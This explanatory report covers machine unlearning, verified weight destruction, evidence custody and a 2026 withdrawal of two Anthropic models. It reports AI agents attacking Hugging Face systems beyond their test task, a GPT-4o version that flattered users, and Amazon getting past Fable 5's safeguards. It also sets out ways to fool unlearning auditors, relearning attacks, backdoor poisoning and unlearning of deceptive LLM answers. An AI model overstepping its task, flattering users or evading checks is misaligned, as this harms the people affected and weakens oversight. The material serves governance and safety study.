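Exact removal can take very little computation if the model is simple enough. Suppose an office door system represents an employee by the average of four photo embeddings, and the first number in each embedding is 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. The average of these numbers is 0.6. To remove the last photo, the system computes (4 × 0.6 − 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.7, which is exactly the average of the other three. Achille and colleagues describe classifiers that work this way. The network that computed the embeddings must also have been trained on lawful data.

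Differential privacy also requires preparation, because engineers must add noise during training so that any small part of the data has little effect on the model. Achille and colleagues suggest that a company might then have nothing to remove when one person asks for deletion, though large groups of data remain a problem. Bourtoule and colleagues object that each person's data still has a small influence, so differential privacy is not exact unlearning.

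### Approximate unlearning

Most developers did not prepare for deletion, so they have to change the finished weights. One common method reverses the usual training for the unwanted material. It adjusts the weights to reduce:

(error on material to keep) − (error on material to remove)

One method trains the model on an objective with two terms. The first limits damage to the model's performance on everything else, and the second rewards the model for getting the unwanted material wrong. Another method trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token when it processes the unwanted material. A third, called RMU, scrambles the model's internal activations on that material.

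These methods need little labelled data, less than 0.01% of the training data in the experiments in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). But they don't guarantee that the unwanted material has left the weights, and the only evidence that it has is a set of test scores.

Tests of unlearning can also miss a lot. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the evaluation of unlearning as an unsolved problem. Its open questions include whether a model that has lost a concept in English still has it in other languages, and how to avoid removing harmless concepts along with the unwanted one. *LACUNA* (2026) describes planting personal details in known parts of several models to check directly whether an unlearning method changed the right weights.

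#### Whether the knowledge comes back

A common test of unlearning is to train the model a little more and see whether the knowledge returns. Many researchers use WMDP, a multiple-choice quiz on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

| Test | What the researchers removed | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) | Hazardous biology, by three methods | 200 steps of eight examples | Nearly all the lost performance returned |
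| *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity, by RMU and a variant | A modest amount | Accuracy rose by 27 and 30 percentage points |
| *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) | Deceptive answers | 10 examples, then 25 | 2–3% of answers deceptive after 10 examples, 88% after 25 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, by RMU | 13 million tokens of biology | Back to the level of an ordinary model |
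| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, by zeroing the reserved weights | 92 million tokens of biology | Back to the level of an ordinary model |

In the test on deceptive answers, an examiner who stopped after ten examples would have passed a model that failed after 25. In the TRIAGE tests, some models regained little of the removed knowledge because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. An examiner should measure those abilities too, to avoid mistaking a damaged model for one that resists relearning.

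Newer methods do better but still fall short of retraining. A method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed the return of the knowledge more than three older methods did, but less than retraining did. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports an improvement, and it compares models that started with the same accuracy. Without this control, a method that removed less to begin with could look more durable because there was less to recover.

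Enough training on the right material can teach a model knowledge it never had, so the return of unlearned knowledge doesn't by itself show that unlearning failed. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared a model unlearned with RMU to models trained without biology articles. The models that never had the articles needed 85 to 92 million tokens of training to catch up with an ordinary model, while the unlearned model needed only 13 million. This is strong evidence that RMU had left much of the knowledge in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as much as models protected after training.

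These results matter most when other people have the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers controls who trains it further. The Gauss-Newton researchers found that such a company could save the change that unlearning made to the weights and, with little computation, apply it again after each update. The company cannot do this for copies that other people have downloaded.

#### Distilling the unlearned model

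Lee and colleagues showed that a model can give the right answers and still retain what it was supposed to lose. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two agreed almost perfectly, even on Korean text. When they then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

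A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers concluded that distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one passes on the behaviour the developer wants and leaves most of the hidden ability behind. Distillation also worked when they prepared the teacher with ordinary unlearning methods, though results varied with the quality of the unlearning.

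Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the model doesn't change. As α approaches 1, less of the old model remains, so the removal lasts better but the repair takes longer. In small models built for the experiment, the method at its strongest matched the durability of retraining with 60–80% of the computing power. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, it made WMDP knowledge slower to return, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they used too little text to repair the model, only 0.015% as much as Google used to train it.

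If the FTC's usual clause is read broadly, a distilled replacement may still violate a destruction order, however little of the unlawful data it retains. Distillation is more useful when the legal problem is what the weights contain than when it is how the company made them.

### Output filters

A filter checks the model's output and blocks certain answers before the user sees them. Some systems also check the user's request. Filtering doesn't change the weights, so the data's influence stays in the model. Filters are cheap and quick to install, and the evidence that they work is a record of how often testers got blocked material through.

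A company that filters a model's outputs may have to keep the information it wants to hide. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, and one that protects someone's phone number may need the number to compare with each answer. An order to delete all the company's copies of that information could therefore make the filter unlawful. Filtering also doesn't work for openly released weights, because anyone can run the model without the filter.

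Courts have sometimes accepted suppressing data without deleting it. In a 2019 case about people's right to have search results about them removed, the European Union's top court required Google to remove the links from the EU versions of its search engine, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. In the Getty case, blocking the disputed prompts had already given Getty most of what it wanted on outputs.

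### Why success at one goal does not secure the others

The main policy argument about unlearning, made in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), is that lawyers and engineers use the word for goals that need different methods: removing particular items from the training data, removing knowledge from the weights, and keeping material out of the model's answers.

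Removing data may not remove the knowledge it contains. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. It can still draw something very similar to Mickey Mouse, because people licensed their own holiday photos from Disney World. To prevent that, its developers would have had to find every picture that showed the character, and perhaps other cartoon mice. Dangerous knowledge is even harder to separate, because a model might work out the formula of a toxic molecule from ordinary school chemistry.

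A model that lacks certain knowledge can still produce the unwanted answer, because the user can supply what is missing. Bogen and colleagues describe a hypothetical user who gives a model a few public facts about a person whose records the company has removed. The model combines these facts with what it learned from similar people and correctly infers the person's illness. O'Brien and colleagues observed the same weakness in practice, finding that their filtered models could use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt.

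Suppressing a model's answers leaves the data and the knowledge in place. For example, the bilingual model that imitated an English-only one had stopped showing any sign of Korean, but its weights still made Korean easy to relearn.

Bogen and colleagues conclude that no method will be perfect, so regulators should choose a goal and then ask whether the company made a reasonable effort. Many of them worked for Google or Microsoft, which would benefit from this lenient standard. The standard suits filters and approximate unlearning, which can't be perfect, better than it suits removal from the training data. A developer that kept its sources apart, as Shi and colleagues did, can remove one completely, so a regulator has no reason to accept less from it.

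### The weakest method that meets each legal aim

A company usually wants the cheapest method that the law allows. In the table, "exact removal" means retraining the model, restoring a clean checkpoint, or deleting or retraining the separate parts that were trained on the data. Which of these is cheapest depends on how the company trained the model. The table matches removal methods to the legal positions described earlier, but courts have not yet approved most of these matches.

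| Legal aim | Weakest method that satisfies it | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every model developed "in whole or in part" with unlawful data | Exact removal | The company must destroy the old weights and must not distil the replacement from them |
| Honour one person's request to remove their data from training | Exact removal, perhaps in the next scheduled version | Lawyers disagree about whether the right to erasure covers trained models; some laws excuse disproportionate effort |
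| Remove an infringing copy of a song or book from the weights | Approximate unlearning | Tests must fail to extract the work; distillation or retraining is safer if others will have the weights |
| Make a model anonymous under European data protection law | Approximate unlearning | The risk of extracting personal data must be insignificant, both from the weights and through queries |
| Stop a hosted chatbot from giving users protected text or private details | Output filter | The company must be allowed to keep what the filter needs |
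| Keep a dangerous ability out of openly released weights | Retraining without the material; distillation may come close | Users can still supply the knowledge in a prompt or train the model further |
| Make up for past copying or take back an unlawful gain | None of these methods | Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that even perfect unlearning leaves liability for the original copying; the remedy is payment |

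## Destroying the weights and proving it

A company that retrains its model or restores a clean checkpoint still has the old weights. It has to destroy every copy and then convince a regulator that it has, which is harder.

### The order of the work

If engineers look for copies before they stop the nightly backups, the number of copies grows while they count. If they erase the weights before anyone has asked about evidence, they may destroy something a court needs. A workable order is:

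1. Freeze copying. Suspend the backups, exports and training runs that would create new copies, block downloads, and turn off the automatic deletion of old access logs.
2. Settle what the company must keep as evidence, by asking the regulator and the parties to any related lawsuit. Move that material to sealed storage.
3. Locate every copy, using the lineage record and the kind of search that Doorlight made of its backups, notebooks and vendors.
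4. Revoke the remaining access. Cancel the credentials that open the storage, and shut down every server that runs the model, because a running server holds the weights in its memory.
5. Erase each copy by a method that suits the storage device.
6. Check the backups again by restoring some of them on an isolated machine. Otherwise a backup that engineers restore next year could bring the model back.
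7. Certify the result, listing each copy, its location, how the company erased it and who checked.

### Erasing a single copy

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is, and the contents stay on the drive until something overwrites them. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published by the American government's standards institute, NIST, defines sanitisation as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". The right method therefore depends on who might try to recover the weights.

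NIST's public draft of July 2025 describes three grades of sanitization. Clearing a drive, for example by overwriting it, protects against recovery through the drive's ordinary connection. Purging protects against recovery by a well-equipped laboratory and may leave the drive usable. Destroying gives the same protection as purging but ruins the drive. NIST issued the final version that September, and according to BitRaser, a supplier of erasure software, it has the same three grades.

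Overwriting works poorly on flash storage, which most modern servers use. A flash drive spreads its writes across many cells to avoid wearing any of them out, so new data may go to different cells and leave the old data in place. The drive also has spare cells that its owner cannot reach. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, a drive holds 1,024 gigabytes but only 900 are available to its owner, and old data may remain in the other 124. Engineers used to overwrite drives as many as 39 times, but the repetition adds very little protection. The drive's sanitise command can reach the spare cells, but the company has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the command correctly.

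Physical destruction avoids that question if the company melts, burns or disintegrates the drive. Shredding is suitable only for the least sensitive data, because drives now store so much data in a small area. Demagnetising a flash drive is unlikely to remove anything. A cloud customer usually can't use any of these methods, since the drives belong to the provider and may hold other customers' files. Chandramouli and Hibbard think destroying an encryption key may be the only option for cloud storage.

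### Destroying the key

If the company has encrypted the weights, it can make them unreadable by erasing the key, the secret number needed to decrypt them. Security engineers call this cryptographic erasure, and it takes a fraction of a second however large the model is.

Destroying the encryption key, unlike the other methods, can disable copies that nobody has found. If a forgotten backup system copied the encrypted file three years ago, that backup becomes useless once the key is gone. But this works only for copies that are still encrypted with the same key. An engineer who downloads the model through the company's normal tools usually receives a decrypted file, which still works after the key is destroyed.

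Key destruction fails in several situations:

- The company stored the weights first and turned on encryption later, so unencrypted remnants may still be on the drive.
- Another copy of the key exists, in a backup or with a third party that holds keys for safekeeping.
- The company erased the key but kept both an encrypted copy of it and the master key that decrypts that copy.
- A decrypted copy of the weights exists. A server has to decrypt a model to run it, and may save the result on a local disk so that it can restart faster.
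- Someone has fine-tuned or compressed the model and saved the new version under a different key.

The first three come from the NIST draft, which advises against relying on key destruction alone unless the company is confident that it has protected the keys and destroyed every copy of them. NIST (2025) announced that the final version clarifies when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages. A cloud customer whose provider manages the keys may have only the provider's word that a key has been destroyed.

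### The copy that nobody found

An inspector can read an erased drive and confirm that the weights are no longer there, but to confirm directly that no other copy exists, they would have to search every drive in the world. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation already knows where its information is. They warn that if its tracking has broken down, its certificates show only that it sanitised particular devices, not that it sanitised all of them.

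Small gaps in a search add up quickly. Suppose a model has 200 copies and the company has a 1% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^200 = 1 − 0.134, or about 87%

| Number of copies | Chance that one survives, if the search misses 1% | If it misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
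| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

With 200 copies, the company could miss no more than about one in 3,900 if it wanted to reduce the risk to 5%. With only five copies, it could reach about the same risk at the original 1% error rate. Limiting the number of copies in advance is therefore likely to reduce the risk more than searching harder afterwards.

In a real search, copies stored together tend to be missed together. If the 200 copies sit in ten backup systems with 20 copies each, and the company has a 1% chance of overlooking each whole system, the chance that anything survives is only about 10%. But if the search fails, at least 20 copies remain. The average number of surviving copies is two, the same as if each copy had a separate 1% chance of being missed.

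The calculation also leaves out secret copies. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments might restrain dangerous AI, puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary data-centre connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer it in about 13 minutes. The paper calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem" and concludes that a government might be unable to prove a deletion to other governments even if it had deleted everything. It recommends continuing surveillance of any developer that creates a catastrophically dangerous model, even if the developer says it has deleted the model.

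Most destruction orders do not need such a high standard. Everalbum, for example, would have had little use for a hidden copy of its old face-recognition model, which it could not have sold openly. The high standard is needed for a model that can help design a weapon, because a hidden copy is dangerous even if only one person ever runs it.

### Grades of evidence

Cambridge Analytica's certifications show that a written assurance can be literally true and still mislead. In January 2016 the company confirmed by email that it had deleted "the data we received from Dr Kogan", according to Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica ‘Retained Facebook Data Derivatives’*, which cites *The Observer*. Facebook had asked it to delete everything derived from the platform, which would include predictive models. Facebook received no certification covering derivatives until April 2017, after the American election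 campaign.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, later found several ways data could have left the company's official systems. ICO (2020) reported that staff had used personal email accounts for work and sometimes shared data through file-sharing sites. Investigators could not always tell whether those data came from Kogan's app. The regulator required the people and firms it had contacted to certify deletion, the same kind of evidence Facebook had relied on four years earlier.

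The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. The ranking assumes that the company might be dishonest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | Cost | Who could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | Nothing directly, but it makes a knowing lie a crime | An officer's time, plus the search | The officer, or staff who give the officer an incomplete list |
| Access and transfer logs | Recorded transfers to places the company has not searched | Low if the logs exist; nobody can recreate them later | The company's administrators, unless an outside host keeps the logs |
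| Outside auditor's inspection | Copies on the systems the auditor examines | Weeks of specialist work | A company that leaves a system off the list |
| Hardware attestation | Use of the weights on the chips it covers | Suitable chips and long preparation | Anyone who breaks the chips' security or uses other chips |
| Testing later models for descent | Reuse of the old weights in the models tested | Expert work and full access to both models | A company that distils the old model or submits a substitute for testing |

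Logs are most convincing when the company doesn't control them. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, assumes that a dishonest company can alter its own audit logs, so a regulator should ask the cloud host for its records directly. Even accurate logs won't show that someone copied the weights onto a drive and carried it out of the building.

In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key inside it to sign a record of the program or weights it has loaded. The signed record can show which model a data centre's chips were running, but it doesn't cover chips the company never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a company could also hide secret work on declared chips by overstating its legitimate computing. For instance, it could claim to have run one job more times than it did and use the spare capacity for a hidden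 model. *The Closing Window* adds that someone might extract weights from secure chips through a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider.

Attestation might also show how the company trained a replacement. An inspector could repeat a small part of the recorded training in a data centre that both sides trust and check that it produces the expected weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this was one to six years away. It also cautioned that an inspector may be unable to rule out that a different training history led to the same weights.

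Testing later models is the only item in the table that can expose a copy nobody declared or recorded, but it can't detect a copy until the company has built something from it. Tests designed to detect theft also need adapting. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) describes a method for image generators in which a judge examines the original model, the suspected copy and several unrelated models, using training data that the thief has never seen. In a destruction case the suspect is the original developer, which has seen all of its own training data and could use further training to remove the evidence. The regulator could compare the weights instead, but would need a copy or a reliable fingerprint of the old model. Destroying every copy therefore removes the best means of checking whether the company cheated.

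For a small commercial model, an order could reasonably require a sworn list of copies, logs from the cloud host and an auditor's spot check of the backups. Descent tests are worth running when the company releases a replacement suspiciously soon or has a strong reason to keep the old weights.

### Auditing a company that says it has unlearned

When a company keeps its model and says it has removed the disputed data, an auditor must instead judge whether the model file's history or contents have changed.

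The company might offer a log of its training, with the checkpoints and the batch of data it used at each step. An auditor could repeat some of the steps and check whether the weights match. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how to defeat this check. Each training step depends only on the average correction for a batch, and a different batch can produce almost the same average. The company can therefore replace the disputed photographs in its log with lawful ones and leave the model as it is. This works if the auditor tolerates tiny numerical differences, which is realistic because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove only that it followed a particular procedure, and that the proof requires outside scrutiny.

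Other researchers have deceived auditors without forging a training log. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides existing checks into two types and shows how to pass both while keeping information from the data. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes two simple tricks used on image classifiers. One retrained only the last layer, so that the model seemed unable to identify a category it still recognised internally. The other used a program that detected the exact pictures the company had promised to remove and returned answers recorded from pictures the model had never seen. Checks that relied on the model's answers accepted these fakes about 97% of the time.

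Zhou and colleagues then compared the internal activity of the old and new models. This check rejected more than 99% of the fakes. It judged honest and dishonest submissions correctly 98.9% of the time for whole categories and 94.9% for individual pictures. The auditor needs the original model for this, and has to trust that the testing system shows the internal activity of the model the company submitted. A company that controlled the testing system could falsify that evidence.

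*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test based only on a model's answers, however refined, can show that the old knowledge is gone. A dishonest company can take any model that passes such a test, add a hidden section containing everything the old model had learned, and connect it to the output with weights of zero. The answers stay exactly the same, but the old knowledge is still in the file. The proof does not cover checks of the model's internals.

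The researchers also tested a backdoor, a pattern planted in an image classifier's training pictures to make the classifier give wrong answers when the pattern appears. They knew about only 10% of the poisoned pictures. Editing one layer cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the attack returned after one to ten steps of further training. Retraining without the known pictures left the attack working 76–100% of the time because the other poisoned pictures were still in the data. Even exact removal therefore depends on knowing which data to remove. The experiments did not include language models.

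Cryptography can make a company's account of its procedure harder to fake. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), the company publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of its dataset. It must then prove that it updated the model correctly and that the removed records are absent from the new training data. One auditor can check the proof on behalf of all users. *zkUnlearner* (2025) serves a similar purpose with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the auditor check the work without seeing the data. Neither approach can detect an old checkpoint the company saved elsewhere. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) states the same limit for its own method: removing records from the data it uses to repeat training doesn't prove erasure from backups, caches or checkpoints.

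#### How many tests an auditor should run

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, treat an audit as a game. Thorough unlearning makes the model less useful, so the company is tempted to do as little as it can get away with. The auditor wants compliance but has to pay for each test. If the company fails any test, it pays a fine and must unlearn properly. The chance of catching it is:

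1 − ξ^m × e^(−mε)

Here m is the number of tests, and ε measures how far the company's unlearning falls short of full retraining. An ε of zero means complete removal, and a company that ignores the request has an infinite ε. ξ is slightly below one and allows for false alarms. With ξ at 0.99, as in the paper's simulations, an auditor who runs three tests catches a company with an ε of 1 about 95% of the time. If ε is 0.1, the auditor needs about 30 tests to do as well.

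More tests also produce more false alarms. A ξ of 0.99 implies that each test wrongly fails about 1% of models that never used the data. If the tests err independently, 26% of such models would fail at least one of 30 tests, compared with 3% for three tests. An auditor who counts any single failure would punish many honest companies to catch small shortfalls.

When fines are high, the auditor in this game may do better by inspecting less as deletion requests increase, because companies unlearn more carelessly and are easier to catch. The auditor also gets a better overall result by announcing the number of tests in advance than by keeping it secret. But Lin and colleagues count income from fines as part of that result, and an auditor who cares mostly about money may announce fewer tests and accept weaker unlearning.

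The formula describes a best case. It assumes that errors in different tests are unrelated and that the auditor has the most powerful test possible, knows the model's mathematical properties, and knows what share of the data the company had to remove. The supporting experiments used a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 weights. The game is useful for thinking about incentives, but a regulator could not use it to set a testing schedule for a frontier model.

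### Keeping a copy as evidence

Investigators may need the files that an order requires a company to destroy. In March 2018, Facebook hired the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg to check whether Cambridge Analytica still had the data it had certified as destroyed. Cambridge Analytica agreed to give the auditors full access, according to Facebook's *Pursuing Forensic Audits to Investigate Cambridge Analytica Claims* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that the auditors were already in its offices when the British regulator, which was seeking a warrant for its own search, told them to leave. Immediate deletion would have helped Cambridge Analytica hide what it had done, and when the company announced that it was closing, the chair of a parliamentary inquiry warned that it "cannot be allowed to delete their data history", according to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica closes but ICO investigation rolls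 on*.

Safety investigations create the same conflict. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's computer systems during a test that went wrong. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), early reports described a single system straying from its task, and detailed investigations replaced this account five weeks later. If OpenAI had destroyed the model and its logs in July, correcting the first account would have been much harder. Perez examined forty laws and other instruments that govern AI and found none that fully specifies what a company must preserve after it stops a system.

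The evidence does not always have to include a working model. Someone investigating an accident may have to run the model again under the same conditions, which requires the weights, the surrounding software and the instructions it received. A regulator who only wants to detect later reuse might need only a fingerprint of the model. In a copyright case, the parties could agree on a set of test results and let the company erase the weights.

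If the weights are necessary, the court has to decide who should hold them.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps a sealed copy under a ban on use | Cheap, and its engineers know how to run the model | The people with the most to gain from using the copy control it |
| A third party holds a readable copy | The company cannot secretly use it | One theft or dishonest employee could release the model |
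| A third party holds an encrypted copy and the court holds the key | Neither can use the model alone | Losing the key destroys the evidence |

The encrypted copy is usually the best choice for a valuable or dangerous model. The court can later destroy the model simply by erasing the key, as long as investigators have not kept a decrypted copy. Investigators should therefore run the model only on isolated machines that the custodian controls. If the model is old and harmless and the dispute is only about money, the company can reasonably keep its own sealed copy.

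Custody carries a privacy risk even if nobody runs the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that someone with the models from before and after a deletion could often work out which records had been removed. Their attack scored between 0.89 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although they used small models that they had deliberately made prone to leaks. If the company openly releases the new weights, a custodian who holds the old ones would have both models needed for this attack.

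An order for sealed custody should name the people who may open the copy, require a record of every use, specify who pays, and set a date on which the court must renew the arrangement or end it. Without that date, the copy may remain in storage long after the case that justified keeping it has ended. The custodian should also have to swear that the copy has been deleted, as the FTC required of Everalbum for anything it kept as evidence.

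## Withdrawing a frontier model that people are using

Before a company can seal or destroy a model in service, it has to cut off the model's users. Anthropic did this in one evening in June 2026, when a US government order led it to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were back by 1 July. OpenAI has also replaced a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and has twice removed the model from ChatGPT.

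### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards so that the public could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners to help them defend computer systems.

The timeline below uses Anthropic's dates for the main events. The details of the negotiations come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Cai and Haslett's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (2026), and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The time of the cut-off comes from Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which includes the log of a user's script that greeted Fable 5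 about once a minute until the model stopped answering.

| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, about noon | Officials ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company |
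| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 9:57 pm | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time |
| 9:59 pm | The next request fails |
| 14 June | Senior Anthropic engineers are in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The first talks end with the controls still in place |
| 26 June | The government allows approved American organisations to use Mythos 5 |
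| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide, with a new safety classifier |

The public had Fable 5 for a little over three days and then lost it for between 18 and 19.

### The 90-minute deadline

The 90-minute deadline in several news reports was part of a demand made before the order, and Fable 5 was still working more than four hours after the order arrived. Anthropic's source told Axios that officials called at 1 pm, cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to remove the models. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) describes this as a chance to act before the government imposed licensing restrictions. The deadline would have passed at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter came.

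According to Anthropic, the letter took effect immediately, so the company had no extra time to shut the models down. Willison lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes later.

Accounts differ on how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei at about noon and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. He then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. Even by the government's account, the company had less than a day between the first request and the order.

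### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report republished in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The requirement therefore applied to a Canadian using Fable 5 in Chicago as it did to a user in Canada, and also to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

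Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An address or payment card can suggest where somebody lives, but not their nationality. If the company had kept the service open and misjudged a user's nationality, it would have risked the civil and criminal penalties mentioned in the letter, so it suspended both models for everybody.

The government seems to have wanted that result. When Amodei called Lutnick that night and said the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). But the wording would have allowed a company with good identity checks to keep serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model. A drafter who wants a model withdrawn should order its withdrawal, because a rule about who may use it has the same effect only if the company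 cannot tell its users apart. The legal basis was also untested, since the Commerce Department had previously held that remote access to software is not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

### What happened on other companies' platforms

Anthropic also had to end access through companies that resold the model. It asked Amazon Web Services (AWS) to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the AWS notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, the same day. Both companies kept offering Anthropic's other models.

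Anthropic suggested Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, as a substitute, but not all customers switched to it automatically. When Willison's script failed, he got an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, but his request was not redirected there. A program that could not handle the error would have stopped. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that running sessions failed, while new requests went to another model without notice.

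Quietly substituting another model can also cause problems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check whether their contracts, data rules and validation procedures allowed a different model before they rerouted work to it. A bank that had tested a program only with Fable 5, for example, would have no test results for it on Opus 4.8. The law firm also told customers to look for indirect connections, such as a sales platform that called Fable 5 under another name, and to keep records of when access ended and which model they used instead.

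#### What customers lost

Businesses that had planned around Fable 5 had reason to expect at least a year of service. AWS's product page for the model, *Claude Fable 5*, listed an end-of-life date of "no sooner than" 9 June 2027 and a legacy period of at least six months. The order gave customers no notice. One of them, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order.

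Mythos 5 users lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems before attackers could find them. American organisations on the approved list could get it back from 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners when Fable 5 returned.

Individual subscribers lost less, though some had paid for an upgrade to use Fable 5. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026), citing Forbes, reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June. To get one, they had to cancel by 20 June, ten days before anyone outside the negotiations could know the model was coming back. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* reports that those who stayed got fewer days of included use than Anthropic had first offered. Anthropic later extended the period to 12 July.

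### The government's reasons

The letter did not explain the security concern, so the government's case is known mainly from what officials said afterwards, often anonymously. Their main argument was that Fable 5 was safe only as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic had described the unrestricted model's hacking skills as too dangerous for general release. If users could get past the safeguards, the public might get abilities Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof".

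Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had called the problem minor and refused to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. On this account, the administration used export controls only after it had failed to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

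Apart from Amazon's findings, the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had obtained access to Mythos, according to Albergotti (2026) in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that a South Korean telecommunications company on Anthropic's access list had worried officials, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

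In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. He also said that this kind of letter, unlike a licence application, did not need to be reviewed by other departments.

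### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that Amazon's method was narrow. Amazon had essentially asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

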